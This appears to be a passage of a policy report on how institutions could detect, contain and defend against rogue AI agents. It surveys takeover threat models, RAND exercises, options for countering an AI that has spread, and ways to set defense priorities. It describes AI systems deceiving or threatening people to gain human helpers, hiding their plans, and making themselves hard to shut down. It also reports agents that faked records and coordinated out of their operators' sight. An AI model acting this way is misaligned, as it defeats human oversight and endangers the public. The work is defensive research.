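Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency had outages between November 11 and 17, 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused any of them, though the week's failures looked to many people like the start of something worse. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

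The grounding is still evidence about terrain because it shows how much air traffic a fault in one network can stop even when the aircraft are in working order. Maersk's ships could keep sailing in 2017 because a ship at sea can manage without the booking system for a while. An airliner needs current information from the ground before it can safely take off. Two transport systems may therefore be equally hard to seize but differ greatly in how easily a software failure stops them.

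AI was indirectly connected to the outages. Organizations have been hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and hurried patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. The school technician in the PaperCut campaign faced the same dilemma on a much smaller scale. AI can therefore disrupt an institution without anybody attacking it.

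### Robots in warehouses, on streets and in factories

An AI system could disrupt a port with software alone, but it would need robots to replace the workers. Warehouses are furthest along in adopting robots. Amazon, which had about 1.5 million employees at the time, said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Driverless taxi service is growing quickly from a small base. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, up from about 250,000 the previous spring. Humanoid robots are much rarer. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra put the number in production at thousands or tens of thousands.

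Lee expected some of this to happen sooner. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects they needed more human maintenance than the thin profits on a lunch delivery could cover.

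Waymo struggled with rare cases. Lee says its software could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. At 400,000 rides a week, a 1% failure rate would strand 4,000 passengers a week, while a 0.01% rate would strand 40. Even with working software, the company has to build cars and get permission to operate them, which Lee expects to take years more.

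Many companies have found it cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and hire a person to put a box of parts beside it. Lee therefore expects people and robots to keep working together, with machines doing 95–99% of a job and a person doing the rest. If a warehouse needs one worker to clear jams, an attacker who takes over its software in a conflict can stop it at once but can run it only while that worker cooperates. Each new robot on the network adds to what the attacker can stop.

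### Whether AI could do without people

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet useful. Cotra leans toward thinking the main limit is intelligence, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, and a human hand has many touch sensors for judging it. He concedes good hands may not be essential if robots become cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

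He sees repair as a separate problem. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas a robot that wears out an elbow motor every week has to go back to the factory each time. If each repair took three weeks, a factory would need four robots to keep one working.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate from a steady doubling of production once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough. If production started at 10,000 humanoids a year and doubled annually, and none wore out, the total would reach about ten million in ten years and pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. Cotra speaks of an AI civilization that needs millions of bodies, while Lee has in mind 100 million or a billion. The same growth rate is therefore consistent with either forecast, and they disagree partly about how many bodies are enough. Lee would also start the count later, because he doesn't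 think a suitable prototype exists.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, taking their unwritten knowledge with them but leaving the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AI companies' demand for chips to push manufacturers into automating this work. Lee doubts the gains would be so large, because he expects factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, leaving people to fix the machines when something goes wrong.

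Cotra's forecast also includes a route without robots, in which a superintelligent system might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably work something out eventually, but thinks it could take decades. Existing robots and factories provide no evidence either way, so this part of the disagreement is the hardest to settle by watching what companies build.

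A post from AI Impacts argues that if AI systems are not self-sufficient, killing everyone would also be fatal to them. It is responding to AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that kills all of humanity in the same second. AI systems depend on people to run power stations and replace broken parts. Their processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes specialists in several parts of the world. An AI might be able to learn all this work, but it could not be sure without practicing, and people would notice it practicing chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying. The argument applies only to an AI that cares about its long-term future. The post acknowledges that an AI without such goals might destroy both people and itself.

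*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to a related objection. It argues that an AI could "piggyback" on human infrastructure for as long as it needed to. The AI would use people's computers and industrial machines, then have existing robots build better robot factories, until it no longer depended on anyone.

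Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* focuses on human helpers. He imagines a very large population of AI systems about as capable as skilled people. They could make money online and recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises. The allies would rent buildings and servers, which would attract little suspicion because they would legally be human property. He admits that the AI systems would be vulnerable early on, because people who understood what was happening could shut down the few places that held most of the servers.

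These replies are compatible with much of the AI Impacts argument. Both sides agree that an AI which killed its maintenance workers today would soon lose its power supply. In the replies' scenarios, people die, if at all, only after AI no longer needs them. Karnofsky also counts it as defeat if AI systems enslave people or forcibly contain them. AI's dependence on human labor may therefore protect people's lives for a time but not their control.

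AI Impacts considers an AI that persuades or enslaves the workers it needs, and argues that this would be harder than winning over a small, selected group because there are many workers, spread around the world. That seems right for now, but its point about detection looks weaker. If manufacturers automate their factories for profit, as Cotra expects, AI systems will get practice making chips openly, as paid work, and nobody will have reason to treat it as a warning.

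The number of people AI systems still depend on is therefore more useful to know than the date they become fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's systems depend on tens of millions. She asked Lee about a halfway stage in which people with cameras and earpieces do physical work under an AI's direction. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would also take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at each mine in Chile and each telephone pole. Cotra would like researchers to map the chain from mines to data centers, count the people in it and track how the number changes. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to find that many people to bribe or threaten.

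## Exercises, scenario studies and expert surveys

No institution has yet fought a coordinated AI adversary with aims of its own, so evidence about such a conflict comes from exercises in which officials act out a crisis, scenarios that researchers work through on paper, and surveys of experts. Little of this evidence exists. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that most research is about keeping control of AI, and that very little covers what to do after losing it.

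An exercise can show which decisions officials would face and what they would not know at the time, but not who would win, because the designers choose in advance what the AI can do. Rich Girven of RAND says the goal of its exercises is preparedness, not prediction. In the military exercise Millennium Challenge, a retired general commanded the enemy and surprised the other participants. By contrast, nobody plays the AI in the RAND exercise closest to this subject, so the AI can do only what the designers thought of.

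### A cyberattack with no known culprit

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025. The 50 participants were seven current or former senior US officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis.

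In the first turn, the participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was behind them. The second turn was set a week later. By then, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

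The best response in the first turn depended on who or what was responsible for the attack. Participants regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and would have moved quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while cooperating closely with it.

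Acting before *attribution* (finding out who is responsible) can be dangerous, but so can waiting for it. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials think the culprit is China with 50% probability, a rogue AI with 30% and terrorists with 20%. If they act immediately against China, they have a 50% chance of being wrong, and may start a war with a country whose help they need. If they wait a week for proof, and the agents double the number of machines they control every day, that number grows 128-fold. The one-week gap in the exercise was scripted, so the exercise points to attribution as a likely cause of delay but does not measure how long the delay would be.

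Participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials can begin these steps before the investigation ends. If isolating data centers lengthened the agents' doubling time from a day to a week, the number of machines would only double during a week-long investigation.

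AI agents may also be harder to identify than human attackers. The PaperCut campaign paused overnight, Moscow time, and investigators can use such habits as clues. An agent acting on its own has no reason to stop at night, and could run on servers in another country to incriminate it. A model deployed by a government and a runaway copy of it might leave identical traces.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Fear of further attacks made them favor more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised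 the communications officials would need to organize these responses. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents. This is weak evidence about a real conflict, because in the script the agents had already spread around the world, and a real AI would have to get that far without anyone stopping it. The participants' uncertainty about what they could shut down is more informative, since it concerned American institutions as they were in 2025.

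### Three weapons against an AI that has spread everywhere

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a later paper by one of the exercise's researchers, examines three options for a counterattack that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide, threatens catastrophe, and can survive without human maintainers, which would make it a self-sufficient AI.

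The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across an antenna one centimeter long, enough to destroy small components. But metal siding without windows would cut the field to a tenth, and large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. One warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover.

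Nobody can know without trying it how many computers such an attack would disable. It would be more likely to damage the power grid than the computers, because long wires pick up more energy. That might deprive the AI of electricity, but it would also deprive hospitals and water pumps. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

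Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the internet has no single off switch. One method would be for all the largest network companies to withdraw, at the same time, the messages that list which addresses their networks can reach. This would make almost the whole internet unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might build new routes through smaller networks.

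Another target is the domain name system, which translates memorable names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. That makes this method politically easier, but many other servers keep copies of the central records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names, so this method might inconvenience people more than the AI.

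The last method is to cut physical connections. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and a small number of exchange points handle much of the other long-distance traffic. Disabling 10 to 20 of these exchanges and some important cable groups would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still work, though, and the AI might need much less capacity than people around the world use to watch videos.

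Any of these methods would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and the industrial systems that run utilities could fail during the shutdown, and the longer it lasted, the greater the harm would be.

The third option is to send other AI tools after the rogue AI. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", could copy themselves onto the same machines and use up computing power that the rogue AI would otherwise have. Others, "hunter/killer" programs, would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to break into computers and stay there. The hunters would also have to remain under human control, and the restrictions needed for that might cause them to lose. But governments could give the hunters whole data centers, an important advantage over a rogue AI that had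 to steal its computing power.

Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though they are still highly speculative. They would also do the least damage to infrastructure if they worked as intended. A self-copying program that fills every machine it reaches would slow a hospital's computers as well as the AI's, and it might be hard to remove afterward. The AI defenders that kept attackers out of simulated networks in 2026 are encouraging, but they had an easier job because their side already controlled those networks.

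These conclusions do not cover local measures, such as cutting power to one data center, which Vermeer left out because they lack global reach. He thinks such measures would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets. The outlook is therefore worst for people facing an AI that has already spread, and readers can infer little from the conclusions about an AI still running in a few known buildings.

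### Digital ground that both sides need

Two of the three options destroy or disable networks and machines that the institutions also use, whereas in most wars an army can bomb the enemy's roads without losing its own. Jaguar Land Rover faced a small version of this problem when it shut down its own systems to contain an intruder, and its factories stood idle for five weeks.

Whether such a shutdown is worthwhile depends on which side loses more. Suppose that cutting the networks reduces the AI's ability to act by half and a country's ability to respond by 80%. The shutdown then leaves the country weaker relative to the AI than before. If manual fallbacks limit the country's loss to 30%, the same shutdown favors the country. Besides helping a country get through an attack, paper records and hand-operated valves therefore give officials a realistic option of switching the networks off.

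An AI could protect itself by becoming hard to separate from essential services. If shutting it down would also stop payments and ambulance dispatch, officials would hesitate, and the AI would gain time without fighting. This dependence could also encourage a settlement, as Goldstein's bargaining model would suggest.

### Extinction and loss of control

Vermeer also led a RAND team that asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried, and summarized the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.

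They concluded that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They considered pathogens a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but much stronger greenhouse gases could if an AI managed to have a few hundred million tons of them made without being stopped.

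According to the team, an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep itself running after society collapsed. Gaining control of physical systems and keeping itself running both involve a lot of physical friction, which is where AI agents have been weakest in tests. The team thought extinction would be immensely difficult to cause but could not rule it out.

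The Existential Risk Observatory argued in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had tested the wrong step, because an AI could take control before killing everyone. Conquerors seldom need to kill a whole population. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI would likewise need only enough force, or enough influence over what people believe, to stop them from resisting. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked.

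One reader objected that this changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods of causing extinction, and losing control would not make nuclear weapons more lethal. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order some people to make weapons or kill others, as many historical genocides show.

The objection is sound but incomplete. An AI could take control without aiming for extinction and, at first, while still depending on people, so two of RAND's four conditions do not apply. Taking control is therefore easier than causing extinction, and an institution would face it first. But the Rotterdam comparison leaves out the German army, which was already fighting inside the Netherlands and could occupy it after the surrender. An AI that controlled only networks would have to hire, threaten or persuade people to act as its army.

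The claim about unlimited time also depends on whether the AI's control lasts. An AI that was not yet self-sufficient would have to keep large numbers of workers obedient, perhaps for decades, and they could stop working or sabotage the machines.

### Warning signs, thresholds and laws

These scenarios begin when the danger is already large. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, examined whether governments and developers would notice it earlier. They found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. A model might also behave differently in a test than in use, and anyone can modify an openly published model with little oversight.

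Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. This matters because containment may fail if an AI gains substantial resources before anyone detects it. Their recommendations include shared definitions, reporting rules and regular drills.

Newer exercises suggest that officials lose time when they have no threshold for what counts as a national crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The participants spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding to it.

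The officials also had to rely on what FlowGPT's developer chose to tell them about its risks. Their government had backed and funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor published an equally capable model with few safety limits, and the officials lost even the influence they had over a single company. The delays in these sessions came from deciding how serious the problem was and what the government was willing to do about it, not from having to find a rogue AI.

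New laws could settle some of these questions in advance, but a panel of American experts was doubtful about them. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 US experts in January and February 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). They used the *Delphi method*, in which the same people answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views in light of the group's earlier answers. Over three rounds, the experts judged whether 11 kinds of legal and policy measures were desirable and feasible.

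The experts considered rewards for finding and disclosing risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising of the 11 measures. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI the least promising. Most of the measures got no clear endorsement, and the experts became more skeptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

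A larger Delphi study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reached a different conclusion. In it, 272 experts from many countries rated 24 risks and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them. The researchers concluded that voluntary action would not be enough without enforceable rules. The two results are compatible, because the MIT study was about the size of the problem, while RAND's experts judged which remedies were practical in the United States.

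The RAND survey is also nearly two years old. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that the government can impose a drastic restriction at short notice when the developer is known and within its reach, though the order was far from a comprehensive law.

The experts in the MIT study also rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and gave lower ratings to hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and entertainment. This broadly matches the idea that digitization favors AI agents. But the study defined vulnerability partly by how much a sector uses or depends on AI, which lowers the ratings of sectors that use little of it. A factory can depend heavily on software without using much AI, so the low rating for manufacturing does not show that factories are safe from AI agents.

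### Where institutions are weakest

The studies identify different weakest points in the institutions, in large part because their scenarios begin at different stages. Somani and colleagues start before an incident and find weaknesses in detection and in the thresholds for acting. The Robot Insurgency players already knew about an attack that had killed 26 people, so their first problem was attribution. The European officials knew that criminals were responsible and struggled with the authority and the will to act. Vermeer assumes that officials have identified the AI and are willing to accept terrible damage, so the only remaining weakness is a lack of effective means.

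RAND's *Infinite Potential* series describes another RAND exercise, Viral Uplift, about AI and biological threats. Its participants also chose early warning as their most important need, together with better biological surveillance. However, RAND produced most of these studies, and several researchers worked on more than one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

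An institution's response time includes detection, attribution, authorization and action. Suppose it takes 20 days to notice a rogue AI, seven to identify it, two to authorize a response and one to carry it out. Halving the detection time would save ten days, compared with half a day for halving the time to act. The time of detection also affects which responses are available. An AI noticed on its second day may still be in one data center, where cutting the power could stop it. After a month it may have spread so far that only Vermeer's three options remain.

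When an AI has aims of its own, late detection therefore looks like the institution's most serious weakness, because it makes every later step harder. Cases of overreach also suggest this, since even the clumsy false tip to the Philadelphia police took two months to detect and report. In a directed attack, institutions more often lack authority and preparation. A school can disconnect its print server without knowing who is attacking it, if someone on duty has permission.

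Authority is a harder problem for governments than for the school. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) points out that private firms do most of the advanced work on AI, and that its effects fall largely on places the state does not directly control. The Robot Insurgency players faced this problem when they tried to shut down robots and vehicles. Private companies, some of them abroad, had built and deployed the machines, and the officials had no arrangement for reaching those companies during a crisis.

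## Setting defense priorities

In the exercises, officials lost time over questions they could have settled beforehand, such as which systems to protect first and who could order a shutdown. The features of terrain suggest a way to settle them. An institution can list the services that must not fail, work out where agents would act faster than its staff, and choose a measure to protect each service before an attack.

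### From services to measures

According to Oberhaus's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (2025), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, spent years closing weaknesses in energy systems and concluded that nobody could patch them all. They then developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a detailed method for setting defense priorities that starts with the worst possible damage and works backward to the attack that could cause it.

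In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) ask a company's engineers and security staff to assume that the attacker is already inside, with every password, a thorough understanding of the equipment and plenty of money. The team picks a threshold for unacceptable damage, such as an outage that costs more than $1 million to repair, and lists the events that would cross it. It then scores each event on criteria such as the length of the outage, the danger to people, whether operators could trust the system again afterward, and how widely the company uses the technology under attack. A utility that installs the same controller at every site makes its technicians' work easier, but an attacker who disables all the controllers could leave the technicians with more hardware than they can replace.

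In the later phases, the team maps the systems behind the worst events, works out what information and access an attacker would need, and looks for ways to block the attack. Freeman and colleagues prefer *protections*, which make it impossible to cause the event through software alone, to *mitigations*, which help staff detect, contain or recover from an attack. In their example, a computer controls the pump that fills a storage tank, and a separate float switch cuts the pump's power when the tank is full. The switch prevents an overflow even if an attacker controls the computer.

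Peterson (2021), who writes about industrial security, liked much of the method but was disappointed that it did not focus mainly on reducing consequences, since its promoters had argued for more than two years that a highly skilled attacker would get in whatever the defender did. His objection has some merit, because two of the four phases involve tracing the attacker's path, and the float switch works whether or not anyone has traced that path.

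For each service on the list, staff then rate the tempo ratio, legibility, digitization, physical friction and reversibility. The most important question is whether a response can come in time, because in the response race a faster response saves nothing unless it comes before the agents have taken every target. If staff or software can meet that deadline, the institution should automate the response. If not, it should expose fewer targets, slow the agents down or make their actions reversible.

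Defending against AI systems with their own aims requires a second list, of the things such a system would need. It would include data centers, AI developers' computers, and accounts that can pay for computing power. A data center that rents out spare capacity might rank low on the first list, because few people would notice if it failed, but high on the second.

### A budget for three services

In this example with invented numbers, a city has $1 million to divide among a school network, a payment system and a port, and expects one attack on each.

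| | School network | Payment system | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 300 computers | 600 payments | 40 crane controllers |
| Damage per target | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Targets taken per hour | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Response time | 15 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Tempo ratio | 1,500 | 240 | 720 |
| Time to take every target | 3 hours | 10 hours | 20 minutes |
| Legibility | High | High | Medium |
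| Digitization | Medium | High | Medium |
| Physical friction | Low | Low | High |
| Reversibility | Medium | Low | Low |
| Loss with no new measures | $300,000 | $2.4 million | $4 million |

The payment system has the lowest tempo ratio and is the only service where staff now respond before the agents have taken everything. The school has the highest ratio but the least to lose. The city can choose from seven measures.

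| Service | Measure | Cost | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Night monitoring, response in 1 hour | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| School | Automatic patching of 240 computers | $100,000 | $240,000 |
| Payments | Automatic freeze after 15 minutes | $400,000 | $2.25 million |
| Payments | 24-hour hold on large payments | $700,000 | $2.4 million |
| Port | Duty team, response in 1 hour | $300,000 | None |
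| Port | Four separate crane networks | $500,000 | $3 million |
| Port | Manual fallback for half the work | $200,000 | $2 million |

The port's duty team would cut the response time by five hours but prevent no losses, because the agents need only 20 minutes. Separate networks work much better, since an intruder who gets into one can reach only ten controllers. The city's best option is to buy those networks, the automatic freeze and the school's patching. Together they cost exactly $1 million and prevent $5.49 million in losses.

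Now suppose the attackers run 50 copies of the agent against the payment system, so they can make 3,000 payments an hour. They need 12 minutes to take all $6 million, and the automatic freeze comes three minutes too late to save any of it. The hold still works, because staff notice the attack within four hours and can cancel every waiting payment. The city should therefore buy the hold, which leaves too little money for the port's separate networks, so faster agents in the payment system also change the best choice for the port. The city can still afford the port's manual fallback and the school's patching, and the three measures together prevent losses of $8.24 million.

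A much faster freeze could change the plan again. A five-minute freeze at the same price would save $3.5 million of the payments, and the city would still do better with the hold. A one-minute freeze would save $5.5 million, and the city should go back to buying the freeze and the port's separate networks. The city therefore needs fairly accurate response times, and should measure them in drills instead of relying on what staff or suppliers promise.

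The example counts only money. A school can reinstall 300 computers, but it cannot make its pupils' medical records private again once somebody has copied them, so a city that cares about those records should spend more on the school than it would based on the table alone.

### What the measures cost

Separating networks limits what an intruder can do through software from any one point of entry. This is less convenient for the port's engineers, because a crane manufacturer can no longer diagnose faults from another country and may have to send someone. Staff also have to keep looking for unrecorded connections, like the modems that contractors left at some American water utilities.

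Automatic patching fixes known flaws before an attack and shortens the response to newly published ones. The software may be cheap, but the school also needs a few machines for testing updates and somebody who can reverse a bad one.

Delaying large, irreversible actions leaves time to cancel them, since a bank can easily cancel a payment it has not sent. The burden falls mostly on honest customers, such as a family that has to complete a house purchase that afternoon. The threshold that triggers the delay should also apply to a customer's daily total, or an agent can avoid the delay by splitting one large transfer into hundreds of small ones.

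Manual fallback reduces an institution's dependence on digital systems, although it does not keep intruders out. It requires training and spare equipment, it slows service, and staff forget how to do it unless they practice. A port whose crews can work by hand can also justify disconnecting its network on weaker evidence of an intrusion, because work can continue without it.

### Authority to disconnect

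Agreeing in advance who may disconnect a system shortens the response time and costs little until somebody uses that authority. The main risk is a false alarm. Suppose the port's night technician sees signs of an attack after five minutes, by which time the agents, if the attack is real, would have taken ten controllers. Disconnecting the cranes for two hours would cost $100,000 but, in a real attack, would save the other 30 controllers, worth $3 million. The technician should therefore disconnect them if the chance of a real attack is above about 3%. Few employees would do that without written permission, and if the technician spent another 15 minutes confirming a real attack, the agents would take the remaining controllers in that time.

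In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) applies a similar test to whole countries. He proposes that a response should be authorized only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage from the response. He divides responses into three classes. Class 0 responses disrupt at most one data center, Class 1 responses restrict networks or computing more widely, and Class 2 responses shut down critical infrastructure such as power, probably harming billions of people.

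Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from adversaries. In an accident, AI systems may interact too fast for people to follow, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash, and the trouble stops once the systems are disconnected from each other. For these cases he recommends automatic circuit breakers, which institutions could install now with fairly little political difficulty. An AI system working against people would adapt to a fixed rule, so he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps, each requiring more senior approval than the last. Officials should keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because a contained system may have left copies of itself that restart when the networks come back.

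Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary in the first hour. They could begin with steps that suit either case, such as disconnecting one data center. He also wants a damaged circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default. That is sensible for a data center but could be dangerous for air traffic control, so the default should depend on what happens to people when the service stops.

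The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization, has proposed a scale for judging how concerned to be about losing control of AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources. At Level 0, nobody has seen any of them. They appear only in research or controlled tests at Level 1; occasionally in real use at Level 2; and repeatedly in different deployments at Level 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of controlling AI have failed.

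Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and the July attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it would be to assign one. The attack began inside a test, which suggests a low level, but the agents faked records, broke into systems without permission and coordinated out of their operators' sight. Three such warning signs in a single case meet one of the criteria for Level 4. A government that tied emergency powers to the scale would have to settle such questions before using them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that at the highest levels there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain the harm. The scale is therefore better suited to deciding when to build manual fallbacks and hold drills than to triggering a shutdown.

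### Matching speed or adding friction

Britain is trying to match the agents' speed. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a national program in which "red" AI agents would search important networks for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended them, under the control of the networks' owners. Futurescot reports that the plans also include sharing warnings between organizations and quickly blocking malicious domains nationwide. Britain already has some form of automated network scanning, but it does not yet have fully autonomous repair.

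In May 2026, the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said the new defenses would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC's more detailed plan, published in July, gave no timeline. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. If both take the full time, the attacks will begin two and a half years before the defenses are ready.

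One argument for speed is that people cannot read thousands of alerts a minute. Another is that friction burdens everyone every day to stop an occasional thief. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests using AI to strengthen systems in advance, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. These measures could help defenders keep an advantage as models improve, without making honest customers wait as a 24-hour hold does.

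Security specialists quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* welcomed the idea but doubted that organizations with old equipment and slow patching could act on what the AI agents found. One asked whether the findings would be fixed or "disappear into the abyss". Another said that weak passwords and poor configuration, which an AI agent might not flag, cause many of the breaches he sees. These specialists work for security companies, but their doubts fit the PaperCut campaign, in which many owners left their servers exposed after a public warning.

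Hasty automated fixes can also do harm. Martin reports a warning from Chismon, of the NCSC, that an outage caused by a bad fix would look to some board members much like one caused by an attack. In November 2026, hurried patching of flaws that AI had found contributed to at least one major outage. An automatic freeze has a similar problem. If the one in the budget example goes off by mistake once a month, at $20,000 each time, the false alarms cost $240,000 a year. The freeze is still an excellent purchase if a real attack comes every year, but if one comes every ten years, it prevents losses of only $225,000 a year on average and costs more than it saves, even before counting the purchase price.

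Besides reversibility, Chismon would judge each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality and predictability. Blocking one suspicious website for an hour is a good candidate for automation by all five criteria, while rewriting the rules that connect a hospital's wards to its laboratory is a poor one. He says agentic defense is not yet ready to be relied on and suggests starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts. Guidance from the NSA and agencies in Britain, Canada and New Zealand likewise recommends introducing AI agents gradually and under human oversight.

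The argument for friction is that a hold or a second signature limits an agent however clever it is, and does not need updating when a new model comes out. Friction needs careful design, since poorly spaced trading halts have sometimes made people sell sooner, and it only gives people time to notice an attack. The technology for Cyber Shield to replace friction does not exist yet, so for the next few years defenders should add friction to large, irreversible actions and reserve automatic responses for small ones that staff can undo.

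### Weak ground or ground still held

Money often prevents the most loss when it is spent on the weakest defenses. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI attacks it had seen by late November, so neglected networks can still be improved cheaply. A hospital that rehearses with paper charts in case of an attack but leaves old passwords in place has neglected a step that could prevent the attack.

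Other measures deserve money because they last. A new model may find a way around this year's security software, but it still cannot turn a physical key. Gruetzemacher wants power systems to keep a shutdown control that nobody can bypass through software, and robots to stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renews their permission. Institutions can also lose lasting protections without being attacked. A port saves money each year if it stops training crews to work by hand, but when the software fails, the people who could have taught the skill may have retired.

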